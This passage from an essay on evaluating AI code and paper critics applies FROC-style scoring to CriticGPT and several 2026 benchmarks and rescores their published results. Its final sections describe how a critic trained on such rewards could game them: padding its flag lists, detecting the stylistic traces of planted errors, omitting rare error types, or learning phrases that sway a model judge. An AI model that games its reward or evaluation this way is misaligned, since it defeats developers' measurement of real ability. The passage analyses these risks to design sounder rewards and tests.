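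An evaluator who wants to generalize to new critics needs enough critics as well as enough programs. Suppose the critics are programmers, and a tool's benefit varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.06. With five programmers, the standard error of the average benefit is at least 0.027, however many programs they read. With twenty, the minimum falls to 0.013.

The proportion of outputs with planted errors also affects power. When Chakraborty held the total at 200 cases, JAFROC's power for the simulated human reader peaked at about 120 abnormal cases. JAFROC-1's power kept rising as abnormal cases replaced normal ones, because it also uses the wrong marks on abnormal cases. An investigator who wants a good estimate of false alarms on clean programs still needs to include enough of them.

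Human reading time is often the main constraint. In a split-plot design, each group of critics reads a different block of outputs. Four groups of five programmers could each read 50 programs under both conditions, so the study would cover 200 programs. In *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs*, Obuchowski found that such designs can be statistically efficient and reduce the number of readings per reader. She compared three methods of analyzing them, which had nearly identical power.

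*RJafroc*, a free R package, carries out most of these analyses. Its documentation, *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Observer Performance*, lists ROC and free-response analysis, comparison of an AI system with a group of human readers, and a way to choose the system's reporting threshold. Toda and colleagues used the package for their wAFROC analysis, and the artificial-chest study's method for crossed conditions was added to it. The investigator has to match the flags to the planted errors before using it. For two fixed critics, she can also write the jackknife in a few lines of code and check it against the example above, where leaving out C4 should give A a pseudovalue of 0.281.

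## What current AI critique studies record, and what would change

Most published critique studies could not run the significance tests just described because they lack clean outputs, confidence ratings or both. But several collected more of the necessary data than they used for their headline numbers, and their published figures allow some rescoring.

### CriticGPT and its trade-off curve

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. CriticGPT attached its comments to quoted passages, so its flags had locations. Contractors then compared critiques of the same program, four at a time, without knowing their source.

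The contractors rated each critique as a whole rather than comment by comment. They used scales from 1 to 7 to indicate how sure they were that the critique pointed out the inserted bug, missed any severe problem, contained at least one nitpick, and contained at least one "fake problem", meaning a bug that did not exist. These ratings did not measure how sure the critic was of each comment.

A critique with one invented bug counts the same as one with six, as in the false positive fraction (FPF). But FPF is calculated from clean outputs, and every program in the two main evaluation sets had a known bug. The closest radiological measure is the horizontal axis of the AFROC1 curve, calculated only from faulty outputs.

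CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing each program themselves. It also reported nitpicks and nonexistent problems much more often than the contractors did. These two results alone don't show which critic is better.

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs and also contained more false claims, so they added a search procedure to control the length. For each program it built 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

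reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

A separate reward model predicts how highly contractors would rank a critique. If two candidate critiques differ by one comment, the longer one is selected when the extra comment lowers the reward-model score by less than the length modifier, so the modifier acts much like a reporting threshold. Four settings gave critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages.

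Plotting the four results gives a curve that shows critiques becoming more comprehensive as spurious claims become more common. The curve resembles a FROC curve in shape and purpose, but its vertical axis measures how often critiques missed no severe problem, not the share of bugs found. Raters recorded only whether a critique had any spurious claims, not how many. Each point also required new critiques and new human ratings, whereas all the points on a FROC curve come from one rated list.

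Contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better trade-off between finding errors and avoiding spurious claims than CriticGPT alone could reach by changing its length setting. They made fewer spurious claims than the model alone, and their result lay beyond its curve, so the reduction was not simply due to reporting less.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which point on the curve would be best for training ChatGPT. In its announcement, OpenAI described the search as a way to adjust the trade-off between hallucinated problems and detected bugs.

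### Recall without false alarms

Two studies from 2026 test critics on scientific papers with planted errors. Both report the share of planted errors that the critics find, but not how many of the critics' other flags are wrong.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert errors into papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. A critic got credit if one of its comments quoted roughly the altered passage and a model judge agreed that the comment described the same error, which amounts to a strict match rule. On a subset of 24 papers, the best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the errors. Pooling the comments from six models raised this to 83.3%.

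They also checked 40 of the inserted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, two not errors and five ambiguous. If those proportions held across the test set, a critic that reported every real error and nothing else would score between 82.5% and 95%. Part of the gap between the best system and 100% may therefore come from the test set.

Recall alone favours systems that return long lists of comments. Two of the other systems, Reviewer3 and 'coarse, return only the five to ten most important comments per paper. Reviewer3 found 26.5% of the errors, and 'coarse found at most 20.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that recall may not capture the full value of such systems. Complaints about a public version of OpenAIReview also suggest that recall is an incomplete measure. Users voted down 283 comments, and a model judge classified 109 of these as false positives and 49 as trivial nitpicks.

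In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The first set proved too easy, so Litvak made harder errors, some by deleting text. The best system then found 71 of the 100. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions. The study did not measure false positives, which Litvak acknowledges as a limitation.

### Studies with clean outputs

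Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, always reports recall alongside how often correct code is flagged. The main evaluation uses 110 faulty programs and 150 correct ones, classified by hidden tests. A language model wrote all the programs, and the errors are its own, not planted. A second model, the auditor, grades each objection as a "blocker" or "advisory", and a program counts as flagged if it receives at least one blocker.

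In a single reading, the auditor flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs. Over eight readings, it flagged 30.0% of them at least once, along with 16.0% of the correct ones. Pooling twenty readings from three models raised these rates to 48.2% of the faulty programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. Repeated reading therefore finds more errors but also produces more false alarms, which recall does not measure.

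Dong scores whole programs, so a wrong objection to a faulty program counts as a success. In a smaller study of scientific results, the auditor flagged 23 of 25 fabricated results, but two of those objections rested on wrong calculations. It also flagged 12 of 74 items meant to be clean, and eight of those flags correctly identified mistakes in how the study had built the items. Counting only the other four lowers the false-alarm rate from 16% to 5%. These findings need independent confirmation, because an AI agent designed, ran and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction, with no human raters.

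*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a free-response design. It used 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, with one clean copy of each paper and three copies containing up to four planted errors apiece. Twelve systems reviewed the papers. A panel of three models judged which planted errors each review had identified, and models and software checked the flags on the clean copies. Zubeldia and colleagues calculated uncertainty by resampling whole papers, which accounts for the clustering of errors within papers.

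They also tested for a form of satisfaction of search and found that the severity of the other errors in a copy had no measurable effect on whether a system found a given error. They could not test whether the mere presence of other errors matters, because that would require copies with only one error.

The scoring could overrate critics that hedge. When matching planted errors, the judges read the whole review, but on the clean copies a model first extracted only the clear objections and set aside low-confidence remarks. A tentative remark could therefore count as a detection on a faulty copy without counting as a false alarm on a clean one. In FROC terms, detections and false alarms may come from different confidence thresholds. A confidence rating for each flag would let the investigator apply the same threshold to both.

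Other recent work measures false alarms with one verdict per item. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tests models on pairs of correct and buggy programs. It treats correct code as the positive class, so its "false negative" is the rejection of a correct program, which most critique studies would call a false positive. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a study of reviewing software requirements, false alarms varied with the kind of objection. The median false-alarm rate was zero when models judged whether a requirement was correct, but 18% when they judged whether it was "singular". Zubeldia and colleagues found a similar spread. Their panel judged 3% of flags on general issues false, compared with 30% of mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning.

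| Study | Clean outputs | Located flags | Confidence ratings | Several errors per output | Count of unmatched flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Sometimes | No, only whether there was at least one |
| Nguyen and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Litvak | No | Matched by description | No | Ten | Total flags only |
| Dong | Yes | Not scored | Two grades of severity | Not scored | No, only whether there was a blocker |
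| Zubeldia and colleagues | Yes | Matched by description | No | Usually four | On clean copies only |

### Earlier uses of FROC in critique research

A search of the preprint server arXiv found no critique studies that use FROC, AFROC or JAFROC. The only FROC paper it returned was Sun and colleagues' statistical work on lung software. This is weak evidence that no such studies exist, since one search would miss studies published elsewhere or under other terms.

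Some researchers have met the same problems without using these methods. In *FLAG* (2023), a language model helps find suspicious lines of code, and the ROC curve counts every line as a separate case. The curve is incomplete because some lines are never flagged at any threshold. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025) describes confidence scores for whole responses and for separate steps, and measures false alarms at the threshold that catches 90% of the wrong responses. Some scoring methods could reach 90% only by marking every response wrong, so their false-alarm rate was recorded as 1. The search model would predict a curve that ends early in both cases.

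Nguyen and colleagues also calculate "pairwise accuracy", which is in effect an ROC area with the number of comments as the rating. They pair weaker and stronger conference submissions, judging strength by signals such as citations, review scores and acceptance decisions, and count how often the weaker one receives more comments, with ties counting half. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 scored 0.83, averaging 22 comments on the weaker papers and 16 on the stronger ones.

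### Rescoring the psychology benchmark

Litvak reports how many errors each system found and how many flags it wrote. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning found 71 errors and wrote 512 flags. If each error found accounts for one flag, the other 441 flags are unmatched, or 44.1 per paper. Together with the detection rate of 0.71, this gives one point on a FROC curve. The table gives the corresponding points for the other systems and adds F1, which here is twice the number of errors found, divided by the sum of all flags and all planted errors.

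| System | Errors found (of 100) | Unmatched flags per paper | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 44.1 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 63.8 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 36.1 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 29.6 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 25.1 | 0.29 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 24.8 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 22.2 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 17.5 | 0.32 |
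| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 16.1 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 16.4 | 0.24 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 9.5 | 0.27 |

The ranking by recall largely follows the length of the lists. Claude Opus 4.8 is eighth on recall but first on F1, while GPT-5.5 with high reasoning falls from first to ninth. Only three systems are clearly worse than another: GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash. For each of them, some other system found at least as many errors with fewer unmatched flags. The other eight trade detections against unmatched flags, so their order depends on what each is worth. (Litvak ran the systems between March and June 2026 and warns against reading much into small gaps.)

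Counting unmatched flags also changes the estimated cost per error found. Litvak calculates that GPT-5.5 cost about four cents per error and Refine.ink, a commercial service, about $8.77. These figures leave out the time needed to read the reviews. If an expert paid $60 an hour takes five minutes to dismiss each unmatched flag, the cost rises to about $31 per error for both systems, with Refine.ink's shorter lists offsetting its higher price.

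Nobody checked which flags described real flaws in the original papers, so these calculations count every unmatched flag as wrong, which is certainly too harsh.

The published totals do not allow a useful AFROC-type score. FPF is undefined because there are no clean papers. AFROC1 needs only faulty outputs, but the flags have no ratings, and every system probably wrote at least one unmatched flag on every paper. If so, the horizontal coordinate is 1, and the area is 0.355 for the best system and 0.15 for Reviewer3, half of each detection rate. Both areas are below the 0.5 that an empty list would score, and the ranking is the same as for recall. Popescu's exponential transformation does not help either, because it turns 9.5 unmatched flags per paper into 0.9999 and 44.1 into almost exactly 1.

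A proper rescoring needs a confidence rating for each flag, reviews of the original papers, and an expert's verdict on the unmatched flags. It also needs results for each paper and a record of which flags reported the same error. Litvak has published the original papers and the systems' outputs, so an investigator could recover much of this. At the reported price, running GPT-5.5 on the ten originals would cost about $3.

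### Which denominator to use

Zubeldia and colleagues divide the number of false flags on clean copies by the number of all flags on clean copies. This ratio measures how trustworthy a flag is, but it can move in the opposite direction from the number of false alarms. The table shows GPT-5.5's results on the machine-learning papers with a one-sentence prompt and with a 978-line prompt.

| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
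|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Flags on the 15 clean copies | 131 | 69 |
| Flags that the checks judged false | 12 | 9 |
| False flags as a share of all flags | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| False flags per clean copy | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The long prompt led to fewer false alarms per paper and more detections, so it would be better on both axes of a FROC plot. It looks less reliable when judged by the share of flags that were false. That share rose because the long prompt also removed many flags that were not false, as Zubeldia and colleagues point out.

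Calculating FPF requires the number of clean copies with at least one false flag, which the published totals don't include. The nine false flags from the long prompt could all be on one copy or on nine different copies, so FPF lies between 7% and 60%. The formula for critics without ratings then gives a score between 0.61 and 0.87. For the short prompt, the range is 0.42 to 0.79. Because the ranges overlap, it is impossible to tell from the totals which prompt has the higher score. The released adjudication logs should allow an exact calculation.

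### When the threshold decides the winner

Dong's results show how a comparison at one threshold can mislead. Dong compared the main auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using eight readings per model and counting first only blockers, then any objection.

| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs flagged, blockers only | 30.0% | 3.6% |
| Correct programs flagged, blockers only | 16.0% | 3.3% |
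| Faulty programs flagged, any objection | 34.5% | 59.1% |
| Correct programs flagged, any objection | 19.3% | 34.0% |

GPT-5.6 Terra has far higher recall than Claude under the first rule and far lower recall under the second. Dong concludes that the first comparison doesn't measure auditing ability, because Claude was much less willing to call an objection a blocker.

The two rules give two points on an ROC curve for each model. Joining these points with straight lines from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives an area under the curve of 0.58 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.62 for Claude. This reverses the ranking by blockers, but the gap is small and the curves are crude. Dong also added the second rule after the study, and ran Claude at a setting that made its eight readings nearly identical. A finer confidence rating for each objection would add points to the curves and make the comparison depend less on how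 each model applies the label "blocker".

### What adoption would require

Investigators would first have to include clean outputs. A study that plants errors already has the originals, so running a model critic on them costs little. Human critics cost more. CriticGPT's contractors needed 50 minutes per program, and at that rate one reviewer would need about 42 hours for 50 extra clean programs.

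Checking the flags on those outputs is probably the most time-consuming part of evaluating model critics. If a critic writes three flags on each of 50 clean programs and an expert needs five minutes per flag, the checking takes 12.5 hours. For six critics, it takes 75 hours. Zubeldia and colleagues used models and software to check flags, but their human check covered only the matching of planted errors in one paper. An investigator who skips checking the flags risks Dong's problem of counting correct objections as false alarms.

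Collecting confidence ratings takes little extra work if the critic writes a number beside each flag. The severity grades that some systems already give can't replace confidence ratings.

Investigators would also have to settle the match rule before seeing the results. Litvak revised the automatic matching several times after finding that it used overly simple methods, and spot-checked only a few cases. Revising a bad rule is sensible, but investigators should do it on pilot papers that the main study does not use. They should set the difficulty of the errors on pilot papers too. CriticGPT's contractors had to check that a model critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts, although the team did not enforce this strictly. Selecting bugs this way biases the results against whichever critic the contractors used.

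In return, investigators could compare critics that report at different rates, and developers could choose a reporting threshold without running a new study. Developers would also no longer be able to raise a critic's headline score just by having it list more suspected errors.

### Where precision, recall and F1 are enough

Many studies do not need the full method. If a critic gives no ratings, its FROC curve has one observed point, and that point contains the same information as precision and recall. With *m* planted errors per output,

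precision = *m* × LLF / (*m* × LLF + NLF)

For GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, *m* is 10, LLF is 0.71 and NLF is 44.1, so precision is 7.1 / 51.2, or 14%. A developer choosing between two prompts for a tool that always shows its full list can therefore use precision and recall, if the test outputs contain errors about as often as real outputs do. If one prompt is better on both measures, she needs only a confidence interval that accounts for clustering.

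F1 weights a missed error and a wrong flag equally, but few users would consider them equally bad. In the psychology benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 remains the best system if a missed error is as bad as ten wrong flags, but GPT-5.5 with high reasoning is the best if it is as bad as twenty. An investigator who knows how many wrong flags are as bad as one missed error should use that ratio instead of F1.

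Free-response curves become useful when critics rate their flags, when users will choose different thresholds, or when clean outputs are common enough that false alarms on them matter. Litvak's study did not need a new method to count false alarms, because checking the flags was enough.

### The figure of merit as a training reward

Developers might want to train a critic on the score they use to evaluate it. Rewarding recall alone would teach a model to flag everything, whereas the wAFROC area also penalizes flags on clean outputs.

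The area scores a whole set of critiques, but training needs a reward for each one. The developer can reward each critique of a faulty program with its average points against the clean programs in the batch, and each critique of a clean program with its average points against the faulty ones. In the earlier example with eight programs, critic A would earn 0.69 for finding one of the two bugs in F3, 0.78 for flagging nothing in C1, and 0.53 for its wrong flag in C4.

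A model could exploit this reward by padding its lists. Once it has raised a flag rated 4, further flags rated 4 or lower cannot reduce its reward, because only the highest-rated flag on a clean program counts. If it adds twenty such flags, each with an independent 2% chance of matching a planted bug, at least one will match 33% of the time. The area does not penalize nitpicks when used for evaluation, and it would encourage them if used for training.

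A critic could also learn to recognize signs that text was planted instead of recognizing errors. An inserted sentence may differ in style from the text around it, and a critic that flags such sentences will often mark the right location. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models struggled, but larger ones did better, so a strong critic might learn to detect the alterations.

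Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, met a similar problem. Their checker was supposed to compare a radiology report with scores from an image classifier, but in an early test with inserted errors, a model given only the report did well. They then paired each of two unaltered reports with each of two sets of scores, so that every report and every set of scores appeared in one consistent and one inconsistent pair. A checker that used only one input could get only half the answers right. In critique, a developer could likewise pair two programs with two specifications so that each program is correct for one specification and faulty for the other, which would make it impossible to identify the faulty pairs from the program text alone.

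Training on planted errors may teach even an honest critic to leave out real errors. Before the developers added the search procedure, CriticGPT learned to omit many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Unplanted flaws make this worse, because training can penalize a critic for reporting them. One of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested raised 106 flags on the clean astrophysics papers, and the checks found only about three of those flags clearly false. Training that treated every flag on those papers as false would have penalized the model about a hundred times for flags that were correct or at least debatable.

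A reward for each flag would remove the incentive to pad. The developer could pay *v* for each planted error found and charge *c* for each wrong flag, with nothing for duplicates. If a flag has probability *p* of being right, raising it pays on average when *pv* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when

*p* > *c* / (*v* + *c*)

With *v* at 9 and *c* at 1, the critic should raise any flag that has more than a 10% chance of being right. Every wrong flag now lowers the score, including the twentieth. But the score does not reward the critic for reporting its confidence honestly. The wAFROC area does not ensure honest reporting either, because it uses only the order of the ratings, so a critic could write "90%" for flags that are right half the time.

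The developer can reward honest ratings by drawing the threshold at random. The critic states a probability *q* that each flag is right. The developer then draws a number *t* uniformly between 0 and 1, drops every flag rated below *t*, and scores each remaining flag 1 − *t* if it is right and −*t* if it is wrong. A flag with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *t* on average if it is kept. Averaging over all values of *t* gives an expected reward of *pq* − *q*²/2, which is highest when *q* equals *p*. A padded guess with a 2% chance of being right can therefore add at most 0.0002 to the expected reward, and rating it above 4% would reduce the expected reward.

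Neither reward protects against a critic that detects edits, ignores rare kinds of error or learns phrases that persuade a model judge to accept a match. The developer should therefore measure the wAFROC area on a separate test set, with errors planted by other people or models, and never train on that set.
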